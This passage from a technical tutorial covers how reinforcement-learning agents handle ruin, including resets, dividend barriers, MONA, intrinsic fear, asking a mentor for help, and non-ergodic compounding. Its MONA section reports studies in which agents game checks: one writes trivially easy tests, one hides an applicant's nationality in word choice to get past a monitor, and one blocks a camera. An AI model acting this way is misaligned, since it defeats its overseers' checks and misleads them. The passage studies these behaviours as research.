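Resets also limit how far risk can build up. If each step carries a 0.1 percent chance of an unrecoverable mistake, a 200-step run has about an 18 percent chance of ending in one, and someone then resets the environment. Without resets, the agent has almost no chance of avoiding such a mistake for 10,000 steps. In Shaik and Venkataraman's simulated robot tasks, agents with resets avoided unrecoverable states in every version, but without resets, even agents trained with methods designed for safety got stuck more often as the hazard grew.

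An agent may fail because it did not learn to avoid the hazard in time, so the failures do not prove that the objective undervalued ruin. One method that plans with a learned model of its surroundings got stuck while exploring, but eventually found a way to cross a trap at high speed without being caught. Still, a good record under regular resets is weak evidence of how long an agent would last without them.

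An agent can also misjudge ruin because its state leaves out something that affects the danger. Baumann and colleagues suggest the example of a delivery robot that might work in either a small town or a big city. Suppose the town and the city are equally likely, the direct route carries no risk in the town and a 2 percent risk in the city, and each trip counts 0.92 times as much as the one before. These assumptions give the following values.

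| | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| Town | 1,125 | 1,000 |
| City | 896 | 1,000 |
| Average of the two | 1,011 | 1,000 |

A robot that knows where it is takes the direct route in the town and the safe route in the city. A robot that doesn't know has to follow one route everywhere, and it takes the direct one. Although it counts all its future deliveries, it walks through the city's crowd because the direct route's gains in the town raise the average. If its state included a record of past trips, a long run without accidents would at least be evidence that it was in the town.

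Exposure is harder to notice when the agent creates it. Suppose a trading agent sells insurance against a market crash and has enough capital to pay out on 10 contracts. If its state leaves out the number of contracts it has already sold, it can't learn to stop at 10, just as the can-collecting robot can't learn when to search without a reading of its battery. A longer horizon wouldn't help, because the agent can't connect the eventual loss with the sale that made it possible.

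### De Finetti's dividend problem

An agent can accept certain ruin even when it looks far ahead, has a well-chosen reward and knows everything relevant about its situation. The standard example comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who asked in 1957 how a company should pay dividends. Money that it pays out benefits shareholders now, and money that it keeps protects it against later losses. De Finetti proposed maximizing the expected discounted sum of dividends up to the moment of ruin:

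$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_0+\gamma D_1+\gamma^2 D_2+\cdots+\gamma^{\tau}D_{\tau}\right]$$

Here D is the dividend in each period and τ is the last period before ruin. *Convexity of ruin probability and optimal dividend strategies* (2011) recounts de Finetti's study of a company whose capital rises or falls by one unit in each period. He showed that the best policy is a barrier, meaning that the company keeps its capital up to some level and pays out everything above it. This puts a fixed ceiling on the company's capital, so it is certain to be ruined eventually.

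Suppose the company gains a unit with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4, goes bankrupt when its capital reaches zero, and discounts future dividends by a factor of 0.99 per period. The best barrier is then 9 units. A company that starts with 9 units lasts about 517 periods on average. If it never paid a dividend, it would have a 97 percent chance of surviving forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best barrier falls to 3 units, and a company that starts there lasts about 21 periods on average.

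Raising the barrier would make the company much safer but delay its dividends. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a barrier of 20, a company that starts with 9 units lasts about 48,500 periods on average. But the expected discounted value of its dividends falls from 19.5 to 12.9, because it pays nothing until it has built up the extra capital. That value already includes the full risk of ruin, so the extra safety costs more than it is worth.

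The result extends beyond de Finetti's simple company. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) gives conditions under which a barrier is best for a broad class of companies with sudden losses, including many versions of Lundberg's insurer, and notes that in some other cases a more complicated policy is better. Researchers still use the objective. In *Equilibrium Singular Dividend Control with Regime Switching and Bankruptcy under Non-Exponential Discounting* (2026), a company values its dividends up to bankruptcy, but with a form of discounting that can represent shareholders who differ in patience.

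In *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, Dutta and Radner (1999) apply the same trade-off to competition between firms. In their model, entrepreneurs raise money from investors by promising dividends. An entrepreneur who maximizes expected discounted dividends is sure to fail in finite time. Many other ways of running a firm are profitable enough to attract investors and give the firm some chance of surviving forever. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically all the surviving firms will eventually be ones that did not maximize profit.

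Whether this counts as a failure depends on who bears the loss. Shareholders keep the dividends they have already received, so the company's bankruptcy does not ruin them. Employees and policyholders may have more to lose, and de Finetti's objective does not count their losses. Junca, Moreno-Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality of refraction strategies for a constrained dividend problem*, call certain ruin "rather an undesirable conclusion" and add a separate constraint to limit early ruin.

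### The case for a short horizon

Most of these examples favour a longer horizon, but there is also a safety argument for a very short one. An agent that plans over many steps can find ways to earn reward that its designers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to prevent the kind that takes several steps by making the agent myopic. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximizes

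$$r(s,a)+A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The second, A, is the approval of an overseer, a person or another program that judges how useful the action will be later. Ordinary training uses the continuation value instead of A. The agent learns that value from its own experience, whereas A reflects only what the overseer expects. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a later trick, unless the overseer approves of the step that sets it up.

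Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points if the program passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and its programs were poor. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but did better on a separate set of thorough ones.

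In the second setting, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinary agent, unlike the MONA agent, learned to signal nationality through its choice of words, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

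The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned points for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the run once it saw a box go in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data from one version of this experiment, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs and the MONA agent in none.

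Ruin is a harder test for MONA because a myopic agent does not learn what it could lose in the future, so the overseer has to supply that knowledge. An overseer who knows that the crowd is dangerous on 1 trip in 100, and expects 2,000 points from later deliveries, should subtract 20 points from the direct route. That outweighs the 9.1 points the direct route gains, so the robot takes the safe route. An overseer who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 would subtract only 2 points, and the robot would walk through the crowd every time.

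Experience does not automatically correct that mistake. Farquhar and colleagues advise against basing approval on what happens after an action, because doing so brings back the incentive to cheat. In the loan task, they tried basing approval on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, and the agent learned to secretly pass nationality to the copy. Basing approval on the overseer's predictions avoids this, but then the destruction of one robot does not by itself lower approval for the next robot that takes the same route.

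In the grid, agents still behaved well when the researchers added a lot of random error to the overseer's approval, as long as the agents could also plan some steps ahead. But in the best of Heath's runs with a learned overseer, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under a perfect overseer. These were small trials with very short training, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat.

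Heath suggests testing the method on trading agents. Such an agent can learn to make small, steady profits while building up exposure to a rare, enormous loss that its risk reports do not show. Myopic training would remove its incentive to plan this strategy over many trades. But the agent would still have an incentive to sell crash insurance for the immediate premium, so the overseer would have to recognize the danger in each sale.

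An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that its overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback too great for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct, and proposed the method for much more capable ones. As a compromise, the agent can count a few future rewards and rely on approval for the rest. In the grid, longer horizons tended to improve performance, but they also made the agent more likely to block the camera. The delivery robot has to count at least 12 trips before the safe route scores higher. If cheating becomes worthwhile at a shorter horizon, no horizon both prevents cheating and favors the safe route, and the robot's survival depends on the overseer's estimate of the crowd.

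## Catastrophes that training never shows

An overseer who judges how dangerous the crowd is needs evidence, and so does an agent that learns from its own experience. Suppose the crowd destroys a robot on 1 trip in 2,000, and the robot trains on 1,000 simulated trips along the direct route. The chance that none of them ends in disaster is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.61$$

In the 61 percent of cases where the robot meets no disaster in 1,000 trips, it learns from data in which the direct route is perfectly safe. A longer horizon or a heavier penalty doesn't help, because the robot multiplies the loss by an estimated risk of zero. In the other 39 percent, it meets at least one disaster, so if it estimates the risk from the observed frequency, its estimate is at least twice the true risk.

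### What a clean record proves

Designers run into the same limit when they test a finished agent. Let p be the probability that the agent fails in any one episode. The highest value of p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce a clean record over n episodes only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, according to an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, the agent has only a 5 percent chance of completing the next 1,000 uses without a failure.

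Five percent is the low end of the plausible range, not a forecast. Someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would, after the clean record, estimate about a 50 percent chance of 1,000 more uses without a failure. But to be 95 percent confident that the agent has at least a 95 percent chance of surviving 1,000 uses, a designer needs about 58,000 test episodes without a failure. Even that assumes the tests resemble real use. A million clean trips in a simulator without crowds provide no evidence about how the agent will behave in one.

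Some applications require more tests than anyone can run. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash to show that its car is worth deploying.

The same problem appeared in simulated humanoid figures trained to stand without falling. After almost 300,000 training episodes, a typical figure fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would have included no falls 91 percent of the time. Of 50 versions of the agent from different stages of training, 36 never fell during random testing, so the tests could not show which of those 36 was the safest.

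### Searching for failures

Testers can find failures faster by searching for situations likely to cause them than by testing at random. Because agents fail more often early in training, Uesato and colleagues recorded the starting position of each training episode and whether the agent fell, then trained a neural network to predict falls from this record. To test the finished agent, they drew many random starting positions and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent failed. For a typical humanoid agent, the search found a fall after 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it found a crash after 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

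Finding a failure does not show how often failures happen in normal use, so Uesato and colleagues estimated the rate with importance sampling. They tested dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, then weighted the results to correct for this. If a type of starting position makes up 1 in 1,000 normal episodes but half of the tests, each failure there counts as 1/500 of a failure. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three at 95 percent confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid, compared with 510,000 with random testing. In the driving simulator, they needed 750 episodes, compared with 11,000.

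The method requires a simulator where crashes do no harm, and it requires knowing how often each situation occurs in reality. It also relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its weaker predecessors. A simpler search, which replayed only the situations that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents tested, even though that agent fell from other starting positions. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. The rule of three does not apply to it, because the tests are not a random sample of normal use.

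### Forgetting disasters

An agent can also encounter a disaster in training, learn to avoid it and then forget what it learned. A Q-learning agent that stores its estimates in a table keeps its low estimate for walking off a cliff even after it stops visiting the edge. Most interesting problems have too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network to compute the estimates instead. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so training it on one state can change its estimates for others, such as the cliff's edge.

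*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how this leads to forgetting. The agent trains on a store of past experiences. Once it learns to avoid disasters, they drop out of the store or become a tiny share of it. Nothing then keeps the agent's value estimates for dangerous actions low, and they can drift upward until it tries those actions again. A large penalty for disaster doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears from the training data along with the disasters.

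In a simple game called Adventure Seeker, a player stands on a hill and moves left or right by small, slightly random steps. The reward at each step equals the player's height, but a player who goes too far up falls off the other side. The best policy is to climb to some point and turn back whenever the player passes it. The learning program found a good policy early on, but with more training it came to move right in every position, and the player fell. In a pole-balancing task, the same kind of program kept dropping the pole occasionally, no matter how long it trained.

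Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The program then trains the agent's value estimates toward

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and Q is the estimated value of the best action there. Without the last term, this is ordinary Q-learning. The last term subtracts a penalty, scaled by λ, for entering a state from which catastrophe is likely. The fear network doesn't forget because the program keeps a separate store of the states that came before catastrophes and draws half of the network's training examples from it.

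In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In the pole-balancing task, some agents kept failing when the fear network predicted catastrophes only 5 steps ahead, because by then it was too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore extended the range to 20 steps. Training more often on remembered catastrophes, without the fear network, brought no improvement.

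The results were more mixed in Atari video games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often. In Seaquest, they also scored higher but died about as often as ordinary agents. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that trades lives for points, in which case its deaths were not caused by forgetting the danger.

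They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in dangerous states, a perfectly accurate fear network lowers the average reward by at most λε. The loss is therefore small when a good policy can stay away from danger, but it can be large for a robot that has to work close to it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) also gives agents a fear signal, which the agents estimate by recalling earlier interactions.

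Intrinsic fear prevents an agent from repeating catastrophes, but the agent has to go through some first. It can do that in a video game because the player gets another life.

### Exploration in a world with traps

Outside a simulator, an agent may be unable to start over after a catastrophe, so learning which actions to avoid by trying them can be fatal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no advance information about which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result without outside information.

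Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a common goal for learning agents leads to ruin in such worlds. The goal is asymptotic optimality. Let V\* be the highest expected discounted return that any policy could achieve after the history h so far, and V the return that the agent's own policy achieves, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

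$$V^*(h_t)-V(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This is a lenient standard, because it judges the agent from wherever it has ended up. A robot at the bottom of a shaft is optimal if nothing it could do there would help.

The theorem states that such an agent will almost surely end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An agent is incapacitated if, after some point, it never again has a recognizable opportunity with any fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues regard incapacitation as a huge loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world, where even a pen can be dangerous. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1.

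The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose an agent has jumped from a great height n times to see whether it can fly, and never jumps again. There is a possible world exactly like the real one, except that jump number n + 1 brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it never makes that jump in the other world either, and its return there stays below what it could have been. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable world. The agent must therefore jump again, and the same argument applies after every jump. The assumption about heaven matters because an agent that already received nearly the maximum reward forever would have nothing to gain from jumping.

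If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, an agent that keeps trying forever will certainly be destroyed. The theorem doesn't establish when this will happen, and an agent that explores less and less often might last a long time.

Agents with this guarantee exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and proves that Inq has the guarantee if its horizon is bounded. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq and the other known examples try everything even in worlds that contain a heaven.

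An agent that simply maximizes expected reward given its beliefs may eventually stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always earns half a point. A second action earns nothing until some unknown time and one point after that, and the agent starts out 50 percent sure that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the beginning is worthwhile. If the agent instead tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the action will never earn anything, and it is better off not trying again.

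So the theorem is an argument against requiring an agent to be optimal in every possible world, and an agent can maximize reward without meeting that requirement. But such an agent's initial beliefs affect when it stops exploring. If it starts out too confident that the crowd is harmless, it will walk through the crowd.

### Assuming the worst

An agent can protect itself against overconfidence by giving weight to the bad possibilities it has not ruled out. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. At each step, it takes the most probable models until together they cover more than a share β of the total probability, for example 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

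$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here 𝓜_β is the set of models the agent considers, and V is the expected return of policy π if model ν is true. The agent can also defer to a mentor, which may be a person or a program known to be safe. It defers when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every available policy has a worst-case expected return of zero.

This agent probably won't cause a disaster that has never happened before, even if nobody has told it what counts as a disaster. For any event E that a computer could check for within a set budget, consider a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to this model. Then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice, over its whole life, is at least

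$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

The proof works because this gloomy model predicts exactly the same experiences as the true one until E happens, so no evidence before then can favor the true model over it. If β is close enough to 1, the gloomy model therefore stays in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w, the probability of the true model, is one in a million, the designer must set the pessimism level β to 0.99999999 for the bound to reach 99 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise w before the agent takes over.

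The agent also avoids harmless and useful events that have never happened, because the proof doesn't distinguish them from disasters. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. If the mentor flips a coin between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent learns to favor that one. In the long run, its expected return is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. However, the true world has to be among its models, and the calculation is feasible only when the set of models is very simple. The mentor must also avoid the disaster, because the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does.

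### Asking for help

Other methods rely on the mentor to explore. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own, and it asked for help on about 7 percent of steps. It has no overall guarantee of safety, because it can still misjudge an unfamiliar square and enter a trap when acting by itself.

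Plaut and colleagues asked how many questions an agent must ask a mentor to avoid catastrophe over T steps. They first showed that, without further assumptions about the mentor's policy, there are problems in which an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if its number of questions grows more slowly than T, even though the mentor never would. To construct such a problem, they divided the possible situations into many small sections and chose the safe action in each independently. A question about one section then gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that the risks add up.

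The positive result needs two assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn, and advice from one situation must carry over to similar ones. Formally, following the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x can change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between them. The agent learns to imitate the mentor, and asks whenever the present situation is too far from those in which the mentor has recommended the action it is about to take. Its imitation is then rarely wrong, and its errors carry little risk. The expected gap between the mentor's and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the expected number of questions, are at most of the order of

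$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T+D^n\right)$$

In these bounds, n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, d measures the complexity of the class of policies, and D is the greatest distance between situations. The number σ is smaller when situations can concentrate on a few kinds. The total risk falls as T grows because the agent sets a stricter threshold for asking when the run is longer.

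An agent could satisfy this guarantee by doing nothing useful. In their 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extend it to reward. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. By this measure, a robot in a shaft keeps losing ground to a mentor who would have stayed out, whereas asymptotic optimality would forgive the fall. The expected shortfall and the expected number of questions are at most of the order of

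$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T+\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\qquad\text{and}\qquad T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}+D^n\right)$$

The total shortfall and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so their averages per step approach zero, even though the agent gets no resets and starts with no knowledge of its environment.

In practice, they may approach zero very slowly. Over a million steps, the power of T in these bounds is about 32,000 if one dimension is enough to describe a situation, 530,000 with 10 dimensions and 930,000 with 100. These figures are upper limits that leave out the constants, and a real agent might need fewer questions, especially if it started with some data. The agent also has to recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no existing method can do, and the mentor must always be available to answer before the agent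 acts. A person supervising a surgical robot might manage that, but a trading agent that places orders every millisecond can't wait for a person to answer.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) takes a more practical approach for simulated robots. Its agent learns to detect and avoid states it can't get out of, such as an object having fallen off the table, and calls for help if it enters one. This works because someone can put the object back. The agent needed less practice and fewer interventions than earlier methods.

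For cases without a mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn from accidents that are bad but not catastrophic, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Their model doesn't cover this, and it would work only if small accidents helped predict large ones, which an insurer with heavy-tailed claims can't count on.

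## Compounding gains: when the average grows and most runs shrink

A trap ends an agent's gains in a single step. When gains and losses compound, an agent can lose nearly everything without meeting a trap, even in a game that has favorable odds and that it fully understands. In the standard example, from Peters and Gell-Mann's *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), a player starts with one dollar and repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Each toss raises the player's current wealth by 50 percent on heads and lowers it by 40 percent on tails.

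### One coin, two answers

In each round, the average wealth over all possible runs grows by a factor of (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. After 100 rounds it has grown by a factor of

$$1.05^{100}\approx 131$$

Most runs do far worse. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10 percent. A run with 50 heads and 50 tails therefore ends with this share of the starting wealth:

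$$0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$$

That half a percent is the median result. A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to finish ahead, and only about 14 percent of runs have that many.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Runs that are ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.014% |

The average grows because of a few extremely lucky runs. After 100 rounds, about half of the average comes from runs with 72 or more heads, and only about 1 run in 160,000 has that many. Someone who simulated 1,000 runs would probably see none of these and usually get an average well below 131.

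Suppose the player can choose a share F of wealth to stake each round. Expected wealth after T rounds is the starting wealth multiplied by (1 + 0.05F)^T, which is highest at F = 1 for every T. An agent that maximizes expected wealth therefore stakes everything in every round. Discounting doesn't change this, because a larger stake raises the expected reward in each round.

Wealth never reaches zero in this game, since a loss of 40 percent always leaves 60 percent. There is therefore no absorbing state, and a player at the median after 100 rounds could win everything back with 13 heads in a row. A longer horizon can prevent the destruction of the delivery robot, but it doesn't help in the coin toss, because the agent counts all its losses and rare, enormous gains still outweigh them.

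Real money can run out, because nobody can stake less than a cent. In the median run, a player who starts with $100 and stakes everything each round falls below one cent after about 175 rounds. But ending any run that falls below one cent would lower the average by only about one part in a million, because the runs that contribute most to the average almost never come close to zero. An agent that maximizes expected wealth over a long game would still stake everything unless it was already nearly broke.

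### Ergodicity

The average and the median run come apart because the first is taken over many parallel runs, while a player lives through one run over time. A process is ergodic if an average over many parallel runs equals the average over one very long run. Baumann and colleagues, in their 2026 tutorial, define this for rewards. If r with subscript t and superscript i is the reward at step t of run i, the rewards are ergodic when, for every step and every run,

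$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_t^{(j)}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k^{(i)}$$

with probability 1. An agent that earns either nothing or 200 points a day on a coin flip meets this condition, because both averages are 100.

In the compounding coin toss, the average reward across many runs differs from the average reward over time in a single run. This is the case when the reward is the change in wealth and the player stakes everything each round. The average across many runs is positive and grows by 5 percent every round. In a single run, wealth almost surely shrinks toward zero. A player who starts with one dollar loses nearly all of it, but that loss is spread over more and more rounds, so the average reward per round approaches zero.

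Baumann and colleagues also use a looser definition, which compares the two averages only after a long time. They prove that a process meets it if the number of states is finite, the process does not repeat in a fixed cycle, and the policy leads to the same long-run pattern from every starting point. A process can be ergodic in this sense even when ruin is certain. On the direct route, almost every delivery robot is eventually wrecked, so both averages approach zero and the definition is satisfied. An agent can also lose nearly everything in a non-ergodic process that has no absorbing state.

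A designer might hope to fix the coin toss by maximizing the long-run average reward:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_1+R_2+\cdots+R_T\right]$$

This objective keeps the delivery robot on the safe route, but it doesn't help here. It averages over all runs before letting time T grow, so it includes the lucky runs. At full stakes, the expected total grows exponentially. Dividing by T doesn't offset that growth, so staking everything still looks best.

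Following a single run instead of taking the expectation isn't enough to rank stakes either. The average change in wealth per round approaches zero for every stake at which wealth shrinks in the long run, and infinity for every stake at which it grows. This average therefore distinguishes growing runs from shrinking ones, but can't show which of two growing runs is better.

The logarithm solves this problem because it turns multiplication into addition. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the factors by which wealth changes, each either 1.5 or 0.6, then

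$$\ln W_T=\ln W_0+\ln x_1+\ln x_2+\cdots+\ln x_T$$

Each round adds 0.405 or subtracts 0.511 with equal chance, however rich the player is. The average over many runs is −0.053 in every round, and by the law of large numbers, the average along almost every long run approaches the same figure. Changes in the logarithm of wealth are therefore ergodic, although changes in wealth are not. A growth rate of −0.053 means a loss of about 5 percent per round. With a stake of F, the growth rate is

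$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0.5F)+\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-0.4F)$$

It is positive for any stake below half the player's wealth and highest at a quarter, the Kelly fraction for this coin.

### Agents that learn to lose

A learning program trains on only a sample of runs, which might not include the lucky ones that make full stakes look attractive. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that changes a policy in small steps toward actions that did better than expected. The agent started with 100 points, chose a stake in each round and received the change in its wealth as its reward. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

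The median run ended with 0.00025 points. A constant stake of about 69 percent would give the same median, so the agent was less reckless than a perfect maximizer of expected wealth but still staked far too much. Baumann and colleagues attribute this to a few very high returns during training, which made risky stakes look valuable.

The average over those 100 runs was 115 points. Over a million runs, it rose to about 48,000. Even that may be far below the true expectation, which would be around 4 × 10¹⁶ points for a constant stake of 69 percent.

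They then trained one PPO agent on changes in the logarithm of wealth and another on changes in a transformation that the program had learned from data. Both agents made money in the median run.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |

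A constant stake of a quarter would give a median of about 49,800, so neither agent found the best policy. The learned transformation may have beaten the logarithm by chance, because results varied between training runs. Some agents trained on transformed rewards learned to stake nothing.

### Learning the transformation

Baumann and colleagues could choose the logarithm because they knew the rules of the game. Without that knowledge, a program has to find an ergodicity transformation, a function h of the agent's total reward whose changes are ergodic.

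Their program first records one run at full stakes. It then estimates v(u), the average squared size of the next change when the total is u, by fitting a smooth curve to the recorded changes. From this it computes

$$h(x)=\int^{x}\frac{du}{\sqrt{v(u)}}$$

and trains the agent on changes in h. The function rises slowly where changes tend to be large and quickly where they tend to be small, so that steps at different levels of wealth become comparable in size. In the coin toss at full stakes, v(u) is 0.205u². The integral is then the logarithm of x divided by about 0.45, plus a constant, so with enough data the program recovers the logarithm without knowing the rules.

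Making the changes similar in size does not guarantee that they are ergodic, because their average could still drift. The method also needs a complete run before it can learn anything. That run came from staking everything, which is harmless only in a simulation. Finally, the transformation h depends only on the total reward so far, but a robot whose risks depend on its battery charge would need one that also depends on the charge.

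For more general tasks, Baumann and colleagues built the method into REINFORCE, an older algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode, and recomputed the transformation at each update. They tested it on two standard simulations, changing the equipment after training. In the pole-balancing task, the pole was twice as long in the test, and the new version did slightly better than ordinary REINFORCE. In the other task, one link of a two-link robot arm was longer in the test, and only the new version succeeded. These tests, with five runs each, are evidence that the transformation helps an agent cope with altered equipment. They don't involve compounding wealth, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would protect a trading account.

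### The geometric mean

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, put the growth rate into the objective directly:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2R_3+\cdots\right]+\lambda\,G_{\pi}$$

Here G is the growth rate along one long run under policy π, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on G. When wealth compounds, the long-run growth factor is the geometric mean of the individual growth factors. For the coin toss at full stakes, this is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.949.

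Ordinary rewards can be negative, and a geometric mean can't handle negative numbers. Sheng and Baumann therefore use a substitute. The program adds up N consecutive rewards, takes the Nth root of the size of the total S, and restores its sign:

$$\hat G=\operatorname{sgn}(S)\,|S|^{1/N}$$

It mixes this number with the ordinary discounted sum of the same N rewards, adds the estimated value of the state it has reached, and updates its estimates as in Q-learning.

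Two rounds of the coin toss show the effect. A player who starts with 100 points and stakes everything in both rounds gains 125 points with two heads, loses 10 with one of each, and loses 64 with two tails. The average change is a gain of 10.25. After taking signed square roots, the average is −0.79, so staking everything scores worse than not playing. Staking a quarter scores +0.76. The substitute is only approximate, because the stake that scores highest over these two rounds is about a third rather than a quarter.

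The 2026 tutorial reports that an agent trained this way with λ = 1 learned a winning strategy for the coin toss. In their own tests, Sheng and Baumann compared their method with a version of Q-learning that also looks several rewards ahead. They used the pole-balancing task and Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently. Their method earned a higher median total reward for every nonzero λ they tried in Lunar Lander, and for most values in pole balancing.

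The method works only when the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, and designers must tune both λ and N. Its theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes absorbing states, so the theory doesn't cover permanent ruin, even when the method does well on the coin toss.

### Playing many rounds before learning

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) keep the reward unchanged but change how the agent is trained. In each episode, the agent faces the same decision several times in a row instead of once, and carries its wealth from one round to the next.

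In the first experiment by Verbruggen and colleagues, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky one either doubles or halves it. An agent that maximizes expected wealth should prefer the risky action until the chance of halving reaches 53 percent, while one that maximizes growth should switch to the safe action at 37 percent. A trained agent's switching point therefore shows which goal it has learned. The researchers trained 40 agents for each setting, using a small neural network and 10,000 episodes. Agents that made one decision per episode switched near 53 percent. With repeated decisions, the switching point soon moved toward 37 percent.

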